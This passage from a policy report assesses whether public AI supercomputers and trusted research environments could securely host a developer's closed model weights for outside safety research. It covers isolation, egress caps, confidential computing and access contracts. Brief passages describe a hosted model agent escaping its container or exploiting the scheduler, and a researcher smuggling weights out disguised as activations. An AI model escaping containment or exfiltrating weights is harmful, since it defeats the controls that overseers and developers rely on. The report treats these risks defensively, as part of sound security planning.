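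*HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes how MIT's Lincoln Laboratory handles the conflict between speed and security. It notes that a delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters on a web page but can seriously slow a parallel job. The fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor hardware, reduced performance by 15–40%, and some industries chose to run without them.

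Users also write much of their own software, so a research computer cannot restrict them to a list of approved programs as an office can. Few of these users are trained programmers. Even the standard software that connects the parts of a parallel job does not encrypt its messages. Prout and colleagues conclude that operators cannot fix all this code and should instead make the machine safe to run it on. On Isambard-AI, Alam and colleagues found that the usual isolation by virtual machines did not suit a system that had to deliver bare-metal speed.

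### What keeps one project from another

Without virtual machines, an operator has to combine several weaker barriers. Lincoln Laboratory's scheduler gives each compute node to one user at a time (*whole-node scheduling*), and users can log in to a compute node only while one of their own jobs is running there. Many other sites put several users' jobs on one node to avoid wasting capacity, but those users then share its processors, memory and operating system.

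File permissions are the main protection for files on shared storage. Linux normally lets the owner of a file decide who may read it, so a careless user can open a private file to everyone on the machine. The laboratory changed the operating system so that users can share files only within an approved project group, whose leaders decide who joins.

The laboratory also hides each user's programs and queued jobs from other users. This protected it from a flaw in Slurm, a widely used scheduler, before the flaw was public.

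Ordinary firewalls work poorly on these machines. *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (2016) explains that the scheduler can run a program on any node and that several users may share that node, so a node's address does not show whose traffic it is sending. The laboratory's own firewall checks who owns the programs at both ends of a connection and, by default, allows the connection only if the same user owns both.

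Isambard-AI divides its fast network into virtual networks. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods write in *Isambard-AI* that each data packet carries a label identifying its virtual network. Users cannot see or change this label, and the network hardware blocks traffic between different labels. This is a stronger barrier than file permissions, because a user who gained control of a program could not simply rewrite the label.

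Many AI researchers run their software in *containers*, which package a program with the other software it needs, making it easy to move between machines. The containers on a node normally share one operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, so they separate users less firmly than virtual machines do. A host should not rely on containers alone to protect weights.

### What every project still shares

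These barriers leave four things in common: the file system, the fast network, the scheduler and the administrators.

Isambard-AI's main file system holds about 20 petabytes on dedicated servers. Users cannot log in to those servers or run programs on them, which removes one way of attacking the storage. But the same servers hold all users' files, and the same staff manage them. The network hardware enforces the virtual networks, but administrators assign nodes to them. The scheduler controls access to nodes, so a mistake in its settings could give reserved nodes to the wrong project.

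Administrators matter most, because they can change nearly all the other protections and can generally read whatever a node is working on.

When McIntosh-Smith and colleagues described Isambard-AI in April 2024, its management software offered "soft" multi-tenancy, and the manufacturer planned to strengthen the isolation between tenants. In slides for the SC25 supercomputing conference late the following year, the American security company ShorePoint asked manufacturers for multi-tenant networks and for tighter access controls in schedulers and file systems.

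Some stricter systems label every file and user by security level and don't let owners decide whether to share their files. Prout and colleagues say these systems suit a few well-defined groups but don't scale to thousands of users and projects. The market for them is small, and one such storage product is no longer sold.

### Reserving three nodes on Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI has 1,362 compute nodes, each with four 96 GB GPUs, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025). Each node therefore has 384 GB of GPU memory, so the one-terabyte example model needs at least three. Three nodes hold 1,152 GB, which leaves only 152 GB for the model's working data. Four nodes, still only about 0.3% of the machine, would be more comfortable.

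Reservations should be easy to arrange. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues planned for bookings with fixed start and end times, and described giving a group of users its own login node, controlled by the group's administrator. A depositor could ask for both, and the host could limit the reservation to a few named researchers.

The reservation would meet part of the isolation requirement, because no other users' jobs would run on those nodes. Some nodes also have local drives of 3.84 terabytes, which the designers intended partly for sensitive data. Each drive could hold a complete copy of the weights, so the weights would not have to stay on the shared file system. The model would still be split across three nodes, so its intermediate results would cross the shared network. The virtual network should keep other users from reading them, but in late 2024 encryption on the fast network was still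 unfinished.

Reserving nodes does not by itself limit the data that leaves them. Each node can send 800 Gb/s over the internal network, so a full copy of the weights could reach another part of the machine in about 10 seconds. A cap on the machine's internet connection would not prevent this, so the host would also need to limit the data leaving the reserved nodes and stop them from writing freely to the shared file system.

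A reservation also does not restrict administrators or protect the weights while the GPUs are using them. Monitoring would stay the same unless the host added alerts for the weight files.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing could close the biggest of these gaps, because it aims to keep data secret from the people who run the machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how it works on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, and on the newer Blackwell chips.

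The process requires an Intel or AMD CPU with the right security features. The CPU creates a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hypervisor and the host's administrators cannot read. The host then assigns one or more GPUs to this virtual machine. The GPU's driver and firmware establish a shared secret key, and data moves between the CPU and GPU in encrypted form through a shared area of memory called a *bounce buffer*.

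Before sending anything valuable, the depositor verifies that the system is genuine and configured as expected, a process called *attestation*. The GPU signs a report using a key built into the chip, and the depositor's software checks the signature and the reported settings. The CPU supplies similar evidence about the virtual machine. If everything matches, the depositor releases the key that decrypts the weights. When the virtual machine shuts down, the hardware destroys the session keys.

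A successful check shows that the chips are genuine, run approved firmware and have their protection switched on, but not that the researchers' programs are harmless. Research code that reads activations or fine-tunes the model has to run inside the protected virtual machine, where the weights are in readable form. A dishonest researcher with full control of that virtual machine could copy them. However well the hardware kept the administrators out, the depositor would still need an egress limit and restricted tools.

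### What confidential computing leaves exposed

Nvidia's protection covers software attacks and simple physical ones, such as attaching a recording device to the connection between CPU and GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks from its scope. A cloud customer may accept that limit, but a depositor worried about foreign intelligence agencies would also need strong physical security around the building.

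Hopper GPUs exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, without encryption, while Blackwell GPUs encrypt that traffic. Sources disagree on whether Blackwell also encrypts GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100, a Hopper GPU, leaves its memory unencrypted and that Blackwell introduced memory encryption. But *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes the memory of the Blackwell systems tested as protected by access controls, without encryption. A depositor should confirm with Nvidia whether the exact chip encrypts its memory.

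Yin and Wang also found a gap in attestation. On servers with several connected Blackwell GPUs, the host runs the software that controls the switches between the GPUs. The customer cannot yet verify which version of that software is running or how it has set the routes, so the depositor would still have to trust the host for part of the system.

Model size is another constraint, because Nvidia's modes cover at most eight GPUs in one virtual machine. Eight 80 GB H100s hold 640 GB, too little for the example model unless the developer compressed it. Eight of the B300 chips that Yin and Wang tested, with 288 GB each, would hold it easily. Spreading the model over several servers would require protected connections between them, which Yin and Wang did not test.

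### How much it slows a model down

The GPU's calculations hardly slow down. On a B300, Yin and Wang found that the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's work ran at 99.8% of normal speed. Answering users' queries was 13–27% slower, mainly because data moved less efficiently between the CPU and GPU. Many of their figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little, but the main pattern also appeared on an older H200.

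Better software recovers much of the loss. Changing one setting closed 57% of the gap in one test, and a redesigned loading program cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1–3% on well-configured B200s, compared with 30–40% with standard software. Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business and have a reason to show that the loss is manageable. A research centre using standard software should expect the larger losses at first.

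Confidential computing would slow activation research more than ordinary queries because activation research moves more data off the GPU. In Yin and Wang's tests, a single program's transfers from GPU to CPU fell from 57 to 12 gigabytes per second. For the example model, moving the activations for 500,000 tokens would take about 83 seconds instead of 17. Most researchers could tolerate that delay, so speed is not a good reason to reject confidential computing.

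### Which of the programmes' chips support it

Isambard-AI and Jupiter both use the GH200, which joins a Hopper GPU to Nvidia's Grace CPU. The GPU supports confidential computing, but it needs a CPU that does too. According to a reply in *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, Grace does not, because Nvidia fixed its design before Arm had completed the necessary standard. One reply from an unnamed poster is weak evidence, but Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, a list for one way of running confidential workloads, also leaves out the GH200, while including the H100, H200 and B200 with Intel or AMD CPUs. If Grace does lack support, neither Bristol nor Jülich could add the protection by changing a setting.

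The A100, which Leonardo uses, is also missing from the list. Nvidia introduced GPU confidential computing with Hopper, the generation after the A100.

NAIRR has better prospects because some of its sites have ordinary H100s. Such a site would also need a suitable CPU and would have to run virtual machines on its nodes. Under the setup in Nvidia's list, it would have to turn on the protection for every GPU in a node and assign them all to one virtual machine, which works well when users reserve whole nodes. It is unclear whether any site in the three programmes has done this.

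LUMI uses AMD's Instinct accelerators, and Zenith also has AMD hardware. AMD's CPUs can protect a virtual machine's memory, but this protection does not automatically extend to an accelerator. A developer would need AMD to confirm what the specific accelerator supports.

Newer machines may offer more protection. Nvidia now describes confidential computing for its own CPUs as well, presumably the successors to Grace. One arrangement, meant for AI companies that run dedicated servers in someone else's building, keeps the building's owner from reaching the data but requires trust in the AI company's own administrators. That could suit a developer depositing its weights, but researchers would again work on a system that the developer controlled.

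### Security rules written for supercomputers

Guo and colleagues based SP 800-234, NIST's controls for supercomputers, on NIST's "moderate" set. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends the stricter "high" set for AI data centres.

The draft from May 2025 shows how they adapted it. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, listed 288 controls. They asked sites to require multifactor login at the entrance and to clear a GPU's memory before giving it to another user. They also accepted that some common controls would not work:

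- Encrypting traffic inside the machine may be impractical, so a site can use a private internal network instead.
- Regular virus scans of a huge file system can slow it too much, so sites may have to scan programs as they run.
- A list of permitted software is hard to maintain when users write new programs every day.
- Firewall checks can delay large transfers. A site may inspect a copy of the traffic while the original continues unimpeded.

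These are sensible compromises for open science, but some of them would be dangerous for weights. A security system that inspects only a copy of the traffic may detect a theft without stopping it. The draft also gives the lowest priority for detailed logging to the computing and storage zones, where the weights would be. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that a multi-tenant machine might need its own version of the controls, and a machine hosting weights certainly would.

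Ordinary security certifications also fit these machines poorly. Jisc's *Beyond certification* describes the Northern Ireland High Performance Computing Centre, which Queen's University Belfast and Ulster University jointly run. Its director, David Smyth, looked for a certificate or programme that would help the centre keep up with new threats, and found nothing suitable. Standard assessments call for anti-virus software, for instance, which supercomputers typically don't run.

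Jisc, which provides Britain's university network, adapted its own assessment instead. Its experts interviewed the staff, worked with them on other ways to reduce the risks, and recommended improvements in areas such as multifactor login. Jisc was promoting its own service, but NIST's draft supports its point about virus scanning. Centres can still get some general certificates. Cyfronet, for example, has one for ISO 27001.

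### The best case for an improved shared tier

Suppose Bristol reserved four nodes with local drives for a deposited model. A few named researchers would log in with hardware keys. The weights would stay encrypted on the drives when the model was not running. The nodes would have their own virtual network and no general access to the internet or the shared file system. A hardware cap would apply to all data leaving them.

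This would use a building, staff and GPUs that are already there, and the other projects would lose very little computing time. Researchers could study the model on a machine its developer did not run. The host could probably set this up much sooner than it could buy and install a new computer.

It would also stop many attacks. Someone with a stolen university password could not reach the nodes, and neither could an ordinary user in another project. Someone who stole a drive would get only encrypted files.

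An approved researcher who could open the weight files would be harder to stop, because the cap would only slow a theft. A model running as an agent would add to the danger, whatever the cap. The nodes would still have to communicate with the shared scheduler, and a flaw there could give the model or an intruder a way into the rest of the machine. Fixes may also be slow to arrive because, according to NIST's draft, jobs can run for longer than a site normally allows for installing security updates.

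The plan does not protect the weights from administrators. The nodes need the decryption key to run the model, and on a GH200 the people who control the operating system could read the key or the weights from memory. The host could require two people to approve every change to the four nodes, but to enforce that rule it would have to take the nodes out of the common management system and give them separate administrators. The current staff also maintain the rest of Isambard-AI, where they need to fix faults quickly, and their everyday tools reach every node.

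By then, the project would have its own storage, network limits, management system and staff, making it in effect a separate tier inside the same building. If the host stopped before that point, the improved shared tier might reach RAND's SL2, which does not cover insiders, but it would fall short of SL3. That could be acceptable for an older closed model that open models have already overtaken, but it would be too weak for a developer's newest model.

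### How the three programmes compare

The table compares the current shared tiers with the requirements that depend mainly on how a machine is built and run. "Not public" means that the programme's general documents do not establish whether a control is in place, so a site may still have it. In slides from April 2024, Guo (2024) noted that computing centres often work in isolation and regard some of their security information as too sensitive to share.

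| Requirement | NAIRR | AIRR (Isambard-AI) | EuroHPC AI factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from other users | Not public; depends on the provider | Partly met: the design allows reserved nodes and virtual networks, but projects share the main storage | Not public; depends on the site |
| Egress limit | Not public | Not public: the university can slow or stop transfers but has announced no permanent cap | Not public |
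| Encryption in storage | Not public | Not public: encryption on the machine was unfinished in late 2024 | Not public |
| Protection in use | Not met on Grace Hopper chips; not public on H100s | Not met: the GH200 apparently lacks the necessary CPU support | Not met at Jupiter or Leonardo; not public elsewhere |
| Limits on administrators | Not public; no published common standard | Partly met: separate roles and hardware keys, but no published two-person rule | Not public |
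| Monitoring and prompt notice | Not public | Partly met: monitoring runs 24 hours a day, but there is no published promise to alert a depositor | Not public |

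## Would the secure zones built for sensitive data protect weights?

Some supercomputing centres have built closed zones for medical records and restricted government data, which a host could use as a starting point for protecting closed weights. These zones already solve several of a depositor's problems, but most were designed to protect patients, and patient records differ from weights in ways that affect which safeguards work.

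### How a trusted research environment works

A *trusted research environment* (TRE) is a closed workspace where approved researchers analyse sensitive data without taking a copy away. Suppose a neurologist wants to train a model to find early signs of dementia in a hospital's brain scans.

She first writes a research plan, and the hospital decides whether she may use the scans for it. She then names the colleagues who need access. Each of them completes a course on handling confidential data, signs an agreement and waits for approval.

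The team works on a remote desktop inside the TRE. They can open the scans and run programs on them, but they cannot normally reach the internet or copy files to their laptops. When the neurologist wants to publish a table, a TRE staff member checks it first. The checker might hold back a table that shows three patients with a rare disease in one small town, because a neighbour could work out who they are. When the project ends, the operator deletes the team's data and confirms this to the hospital.

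Operators sometimes relax the rules. King's College London's *Risk Awareness*, a guide for users of the college's TRE, warns that even temporary access to outside web addresses could let sensitive data leak. Suppliers are another weak point, so SATRE, a British specification for TREs, obliges operators to apply the same security requirements to contractors who have access and to monitor their compliance.

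Most TREs have few GPUs, and most supercomputers lack a TRE's controls. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, have tried to combine the two.

### NAIRR Secure and Oak Ridge's CITADEL

NAIRR Secure, which NIH and DOE lead, is the pilot's modest substitute for the permanent zone that the NAIRR Task Force planned. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for the university's researchers, says the pilot effort was to assemble examples of secure resources and develop requirements for a later version. NSF lists examples from several organisations: Datavant's software for linking health records, Palantir's data platforms at NIH, and time on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge. NAIRR Secure has no single zone of its own, so a developer could deposit weights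 only with one of these organisations.

Summit was the obvious place for large models. DOE postponed the machine's retirement from the end of 2023 to October 2024 for the NAIRR pilot, and offered Summit users CITADEL, Oak Ridge's security framework for protected data (DOE 2024). OpenMined's *One Year In* describes an Oak Ridge project that used NAIRR Secure resources to generate artificial cancer reports, which researchers could study without breaching medical privacy law.

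Oak Ridge has since dismantled Summit. CITADEL now runs on the much larger Frontier, according to *Arx2 Storage System Gets a Powerful Upgrade* (2025), an article from OLCF, the laboratory's supercomputing centre. However, NSF's page on NAIRR and DOE's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)* still list Summit and name no successor. It is unclear whether a NAIRR project can now get time on CITADEL.

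Oak Ridge first developed CITADEL for the Million Veteran Program, which studies the genes and health of American veterans. According to OLCF's *NCCS Introduces CITADEL Security Framework* (2021), the programme needed a closed zone because software can remove names from the structured parts of a medical record, but not reliably from a doctor's free-form notes.

A researcher on two CITADEL projects has two usernames, and neither gives access to the other project's files. OLCF's user guide, *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*, describes the rest of the procedure. She logs in with a one-time code from a small device, normally from an internet address that Oak Ridge has approved in advance. Her login node serves only protected projects, and neither it nor the compute nodes can reach the internet. If she needs outside software, staff can set up a folder that she fills from the ordinary side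 of Frontier. The folder is read-only from the protected side.

When a user submits a job, the compute nodes restart with a system image that restricts their connections and lets them reach only the secure file system, Arx2. They restart again when the job ends, which clears their memory. Arx2 encrypts the data, and a separate system manages the keys. Staff keep Arx2's cabinets locked.

Any of Frontier's 9,856 nodes can work this way, so a protected project can use a large part of the machine. Each node has four AMD accelerators, each with 128 GB of memory, so three nodes would hold the one-terabyte example model with memory left over. In December 2025 OLCF reported two active projects, the Million Veteran Program and an effort with the National Cancer Institute to classify pathology reports.

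CITADEL would solve the shared storage problem posed by Isambard-AI's main file system. Protected projects also get no long-term storage, according to Fuson's slides for the centre's users, so there are fewer old copies to delete. Oak Ridge's chief information security officer approved the framework after months of evaluation and a mock attack by security professionals, and an outside body accredited it.

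These protections still leave gaps for a depositor. The nodes serve ordinary projects between protected jobs, whereas RAND calls for dedicated devices at SL3 and above. Restarting a node clears its memory but might not remove malicious code hidden in the firmware of its components. The user guide recommends a standard service for transferring data in and out, and does not mention a volume cap or staff checks on outgoing files. Individual projects may have their own checks, since the laboratory's managers treat control over what leaves as part of protecting health data.

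CITADEL also accepts technical data covered by US arms export rules. Foreign intelligence services have long wanted such data, so Oak Ridge must already consider threats more serious than careless users. Of the existing zones described here, CITADEL is the most promising place to deposit weights.

### How FRIDGE borrows part of a supercomputer

The British project FRIDGE puts a temporary TRE inside a supercomputer. The Alan Turing Institute leads the project, with University College London and the universities of Cambridge and Bristol, according to DARE UK, the programme that funds it. The temporary TRE is a *satellite*, which depends on an existing "home" TRE for its users and rules.

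O’Reilly (2026), in *FRIDGE*, describes three steps for setting up a satellite:

1. The supercomputing centre cuts off a group of its computers from the internet and from the rest of the machine, then hands control of them to the home TRE's operator.
2. The operator installs its own software and security settings.
3. The operator creates an encrypted connection between the two parts of the TRE, which can then communicate only with each other.

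With FRIDGE, the neurologist would work from her usual remote desktop and never log in to the supercomputer. She would package her program in a container and send it to the satellite through an interface that also lets her check the job's progress and fetch the results.

The satellite has two networks. One relays requests from the home TRE, and the other holds the scans and runs the jobs. A firewall between them allows only three kinds of connection. Jobs run without administrator rights and can read the scans but not change them. The Alan Turing Institute says that even a program that broke out of its container would have no way to get the data out. When the project ends, the centre dismantles the satellite and assures the operator that it has deleted the data.

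The legal arrangement matters as much as the network. The Alan Turing Institute's *FRIDGE* explains that the borrowed computers formally become part of the home TRE, so the hospital does not need a new data-sharing agreement with the supercomputing centre.

Madge's *FRIDGE* reported in July 2025 that a basic version of FRIDGE worked on Microsoft's Azure cloud and that a development version on Dawn, the Cambridge supercomputer, could use the GPUs. The encrypted connection between sites and the encryption of storage on Dawn were unfinished. As of March 2026, the Alan Turing Institute's *Deploy Services* listed only Azure and Dawn as supported.

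A follow-on project received £487,300 for 12 months. DARE UK's *AIRR-BRIDGE* describes plans to connect TREs at the Alan Turing Institute and King's College London to Dawn and Isambard-AI, and use them to study heart scans, brain scans and breast cancer tissue. But UKRI removed Dawn from the AIRR's Gateway route on 15 October 2026, and the government's *AI Research Resource* now lists only Isambard-AI and Zenith. FRIDGE's developers had publicly reported running it on only one AIRR machine, Dawn, which is no longer part of the programme.

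There seems to be no public report of FRIDGE running on Zenith or Isambard-AI. *K8TRE and FRIDGE* (Harding, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that FRIDGE lets TREs extend into national supercomputers, but does not name one. Moving FRIDGE will take some work because it relies on Kubernetes, a container management system common in commercial clouds. Dawn suited it because Cambridge had built the machine like a cloud, as Calleja (2025) describes. Zenith's operators are also at Cambridge and may be able to reuse much of that setup, although Zenith has AMD hardware and Dawn had Intel's. Isambard-AI runs its jobs on bare metal, so Bristol may need to make more changes.

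In the European programme, the hosting entities decide what to offer. CSC, the Finnish centre that runs LUMI, provides SD Desktop, a closed virtual desktop for sensitive data. Users open it in a web browser, but the desktop itself has no internet connection, and ordinary project members cannot export files themselves. SD Desktop is separate from LUMI and probably far too small for a frontier model. Before LUMI-AI, the site's next machine, enters service, a developer could ask CSC to apply similar rules to part of it.

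### How weights differ from patient records

| | Patient data | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief gains from a small part | Private facts about real people | Almost nothing |
| Ways to make the data safer before use | Removing names, grouping ages, leaving out rare cases | None that keep the model intact |
| What researchers want to take out | Mostly tables, figures and trained models | Responses, activations and test results |
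| Attackers to plan for | Careless or curious researchers, criminals | Criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services |
| Who suffers from a theft | The patients | The developer and anyone attacked with the model |

The difference in the first row makes weights easier to protect than patient records. Suppose one patient's record takes up one megabyte. At an egress limit of 1 Mb/s, a thief could copy it out in eight seconds, and the harm to that patient would be complete. In the same time, the thief would get one millionth of the example model. Even half of the weights would not normally make a working model, so the thief would have to keep copying for weeks, which gives the host time to notice.

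Whole health datasets can also be large. One collection that FRIDGE's developers plan to use has 170,000 brain images. At 20 megabytes each, they would take up 3.4 terabytes, more than three times as much as the example model, so a cap would slow the theft of the full collection too. But a blackmailer may need only one famous patient's data, while someone stealing a model needs nearly all of its weights.

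This is the best argument for adapting a TRE. A control that gives patients limited protection could be one of the strongest for weights.

Patient data has the advantage in the second row, because the operator can remove names and replace exact ages with ranges before researchers see the records. A leak then does less damage, though someone might still identify a patient. A developer has no equivalent protection for weights. If it degraded the model until a stolen copy was worth little, safety researchers would be studying a different model from the one the public uses. The other controls therefore have to make up for the missing protection.

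### What a depositor could copy

TREs approve people individually, while AIRR and NAIRR generally leave this to universities and project leaders. A depositor could use the TRE procedure for the few dozen people who would work with its model. A training course reduces careless mistakes, and a signed agreement makes misuse easier to punish. Training does not stop a spy, so the host would need to add proper vetting.

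The closed network is just as useful, partly because it would also help to contain the model. An AI agent running inside a FRIDGE satellite could not contact outside computers directly. If it escaped from its container, the firewall would still restrict its traffic. It could attack the permitted connections, so a host would want specialists to test those with a capable model before accepting a deposit.

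FRIDGE's most original contribution is its division of responsibilities. Under the Alan Turing Institute's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the TRE's operator accredits researchers, controls accounts, encrypts the data and checks outputs, while the host provides the hardware and keeps the satellite isolated. A developer could take the hospital's place as owner of the data and extend its own rules to borrowed GPUs. It would only need to persuade the supercomputing centre to supply a well-isolated group of nodes, not to change how the whole centre works.

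This arrangement could hinder independent research, because the data owner approves each research plan and a developer could turn down a team likely to embarrass it. The Alan Turing Institute allows the owner to delegate approval to the TRE's operator. A developer could delegate it to a university or the AI Security Institute, and agree in advance on a short list of grounds for refusal. If the developer insisted on operating the home TRE itself, it would control the users and see everything they took out, much as it does on its own systems.

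Splitting the work also makes it harder to say who is accountable. FRIDGE's design includes a joint board that is accountable for risk and a working group that handles daily problems. The board has senior representatives of the operator, the host and the body that awards computing time. Madge listed the difficulty of governing across several parties as one of the project's main lessons. A depositor would want one named person who could order a shutdown without waiting for the board to meet.

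The upload process would also need to change. In FRIDGE, the lead researcher uploads the sensitive data, so she would handle the weight files herself, and a copy might remain in the home TRE. The depositor should instead load encrypted weights directly into the satellite, where researchers' jobs could use the model through approved tools.

An existing health TRE might refuse the weights altogether. UK LLC, which links data from long-running British health studies, let researchers ask to bring in AI models under its December 2025 policy, but called the risks of disclosure a concern (UK LLC, 2025). By May 2026, it had banned pre-trained models and weights from its TRE "under any circumstances", though it keeps the policy under review (UK LLC, 2026). Both versions forbid researchers to take models out.

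The export ban reflects a problem specific to AI. *GRAIMATTER*, by Reel, Cole and Jefferson, points out that a trained model is more likely than ordinary statistics to carry personal data out of a secure zone. A depositor would also welcome the ban, because it would keep fine-tuned copies of its model inside the zone. But weights and patient records would need separate zones, each with rules on what may enter.

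### Why output checks would struggle

A TRE's staff can check a table of 20 numbers in a few minutes. If a safety team put 1,000 questions to a deposited model and got answers of 300 words each, a checker reading 200 words a minute would need 25 hours to read them. The checker would also need different knowledge. With its safeguards removed, a model might write working attack software or instructions for making a weapon, and someone trained to spot small groups of patients could easily miss them.

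Activations are harder to check because nobody can read them. In the earlier example, a text of 1,000 tokens produces two gigabytes of activations. A dishonest researcher could replace them with two gigabytes of weights, and a checker would see a long list of numbers either way. About 500 such files would be enough to export the whole model.

TREs have begun to deal with outputs that are harder to check than tables. *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*, by Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, reports on workshops with researchers, data owners and the public, and develops a way to assess the risk of releasing a trained model. A zone for weights would need its own method for assessing activations. An egress limit would keep the raw activations inside, so approved programs could calculate fixed-size summaries for export. Staff could then check each program once and inspect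 a sample of the results.

### State attackers and trusted administrators

These zones guard against more than honest mistakes. The Alan Turing Institute's *Architecture and Governance* treats unauthorised removal of data as the worst case, and says that no single failure in FRIDGE could cause it. Oak Ridge hired people to attack CITADEL. Both are much more secure than an ordinary shared tier. But neither project has published evidence that its zone could withstand a determined intelligence agency, which might combine a software flaw with a bribed employee.

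The host's administrators are the clearest weakness. FRIDGE's documentation requires that the host be unable to see inside the satellite, but O'Reilly acknowledges that the host could still do so if it broke the hosting agreement. He adds that FRIDGE may not be enough for highly sensitive data.

A legal promise is a reasonable safeguard for brain scans, because a university has little to gain from reading them and a great deal to lose. But the weights of a leading model could be very valuable to a competitor or a foreign state, and one bribed administrator would be enough to leak them. The university's promise would not stop someone who had already decided to break the rules.

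A planned successor called TRUSTEE would add confidential computing, so the host could not see the data even if it broke the agreement. Its developers intend to find out which current CPUs and GPUs support confidential computing, but Isambard-AI's chips apparently do not. Oak Ridge's public documents describe keeping protected projects apart, but do not explain whether its own administrators can read a project's data while a job is running.

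### A base to build on

None of these zones is ready for a developer's newest model. On the public evidence, they exceed RAND's SL2 in several respects but do not reach SL3, mainly because they have no published protection against a dishonest administrator. A zone such as CITADEL could be good enough for an older model that open models have already matched, once it capped outgoing data and had suitable rules for outputs.

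The TRE is still the right model to start from, because it lets researchers work with sensitive data without taking it away, and a depositor needs the same for its weights. A host would have to add dedicated nodes, a hardware cap, tools for studying activations inside the zone and a way to shut out its own administrators. It could use parts of both CITADEL, which has the better operating record, and FRIDGE, which has the better plan for letting an outside owner set the rules.

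Hardware is the hardest of these to change later, and Britain will soon choose it for a new £750 million AIRR supercomputer. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) sought a site for the machine, whose first phase should open in early 2028. The department was considering whether hosts could meet ISO 27001, Cyber Essentials Plus (a British certificate for basic protections) and an enhanced version of the Cyber Assessment Framework adapted to supercomputers. Its list does not mention confidential computing or a closed zone, though the government could still ask for both when it buys the machine.

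## Do the programmes' contracts and governance allow a deposit?

A developer needs secure hardware and an organisation that has the legal power to accept the weights and can take responsibility if they are lost. The terms that researchers accept when they open an account govern ordinary projects and would suit a deposit poorly, so a developer would negotiate its own agreement. The host could rewrite some of its standard clauses, but others come from its funders or from the law.

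### If a research team uploaded weights to Isambard-AI

A safety team at a British university might get a developer's permission to study its closed model, then upload the weights under Isambard-AI's ordinary *Access Terms*. The researcher who clicked to accept those terms would commit her whole university to them and guarantee that she had the authority to do so. The University of Bristol supplies the machine "as is" and caps its total liability at £1,000 in most cases. It accepts no responsibility for lost files or for unauthorised access to a user's account.

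If an administrator in Bristol stole the weights, the team's university could probably recover no more than £1,000 from the University of Bristol. It might also have to pay Bristol, because each user's institution promises to cover Bristol's costs when outsiders bring claims over that institution's use of the machine. A hospital that criminals had attacked with the stolen model might bring such a claim. The developer would not have accepted these terms, so the £1,000 cap might not bind it, and it could demand far more from Bristol. A separate contract would better protect both universities and the developer.

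The ordinary terms would also deny the developer's engineers access to the machine in most cases, because a project can give accounts only to employees of organisations named on its UKRI grant. However, the university can agree in writing to admit a project without such a grant, so it already has one way to make special arrangements.

### The ban on commercial use

The University of Bristol forbids any commercial use of Isambard-AI. Users must make their results freely available and may not do research for private or commercial gain. These rules seem to conflict with the AIRR routes that give computing time to small companies and start-ups, and the *Access Terms* contain no exception for such companies. The companies might sign other agreements, or UKRI might accept product development as research if nobody sells a service from the machine.

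A developer would need a written answer on this point. If researchers found a fault in its model and the developer fixed it, the developer would gain commercially from their work. Publishing the findings would help, because competitors could learn from them too.

The university could not lift the ban alone, because it comes from the grant that paid for the machine. The grant extract in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* lists "no commercial use" among the basic assumptions. The grant also requires the university to follow the Subsidy Control Act 2022, which limits the help that public bodies may give to companies. Hosting a company's model for free might count as a subsidy. Charging the developer a fee would reduce that risk but make the deposit look more commercial.

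The duty to publish is less of an obstacle, because it covers useful results. A paper on how a model behaves when it detects a test would satisfy the duty without revealing the weights. But a fine-tuned copy of the model could also count as a result, so UKRI would have to agree that researchers may keep it secret.

### LUMI and the other European hosts

European hosts write their own user terms. In its *General Terms of Use*, LUMI (2026) accepts no liability for any loss and does not guarantee that connections to the machine are completely secure. Users also agree to let staff open, copy and move their files for security and maintenance. Computing centres need some such access, but it would give administrators a contractual right to handle any weights stored there.

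LUMI can change its terms with two weeks' notice, and CINECA (2024), which runs Leonardo, can make any reasonable change to its access policy at any time. A user who objects can leave, but leaving would do little to protect a developer whose weights are already on the disks. A deposit contract would therefore have to fix the terms for its whole duration.

LUMI is more flexible than Bristol about secrecy and profit. It requires research results to be public unless the parties agree otherwise, for example in a contract for industrial use. In an older presentation for businesses, LUMI offered free time to companies that worked with a Finnish academic partner and published their results, and other companies could pay the market price. For the EU's share of the machines, EuroHPC JU (2021) planned to base commercial prices on the full cost of buying and running each computer, to avoid undercutting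 private suppliers. It has since amended its access policy, so the details may have changed. Paying for the time would still avoid Bristol's worry about subsidies.

In return for free time at the AI factories, EuroHPC JU generally expects users to acknowledge the machine in publications, contribute to events that publicise results and submit a final report. None of these duties would require users to release a model. University teams on the scientific track may face a stricter rule, since EuroHPC JU describes open science as research whose results are openly available. As in Bristol, a team could meet that rule by publishing its findings while keeping the weights secret.

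### NAIRR's rules on openness

The NAIRR Pilot told its first applicants in 2024 that "all project results must be open and publishable". It also posts each project's title and summary online, with the lead researcher's name and institution. Teams that expect to produce commercially valuable inventions must make their own arrangements with the organisation that runs the machine.

Columbia University's guide gives a newer and softer version, in which teams are asked to make their products public "to the extent possible". If a deposit contract forbade the release of fine-tuned weights, a team could argue that release was not possible. NSF might be able to allow such a project by confirming this reading, without writing a new exception. A developer should get that confirmation before the project starts, because NSF could also read the same words to mean that the team should not have signed the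 contract.

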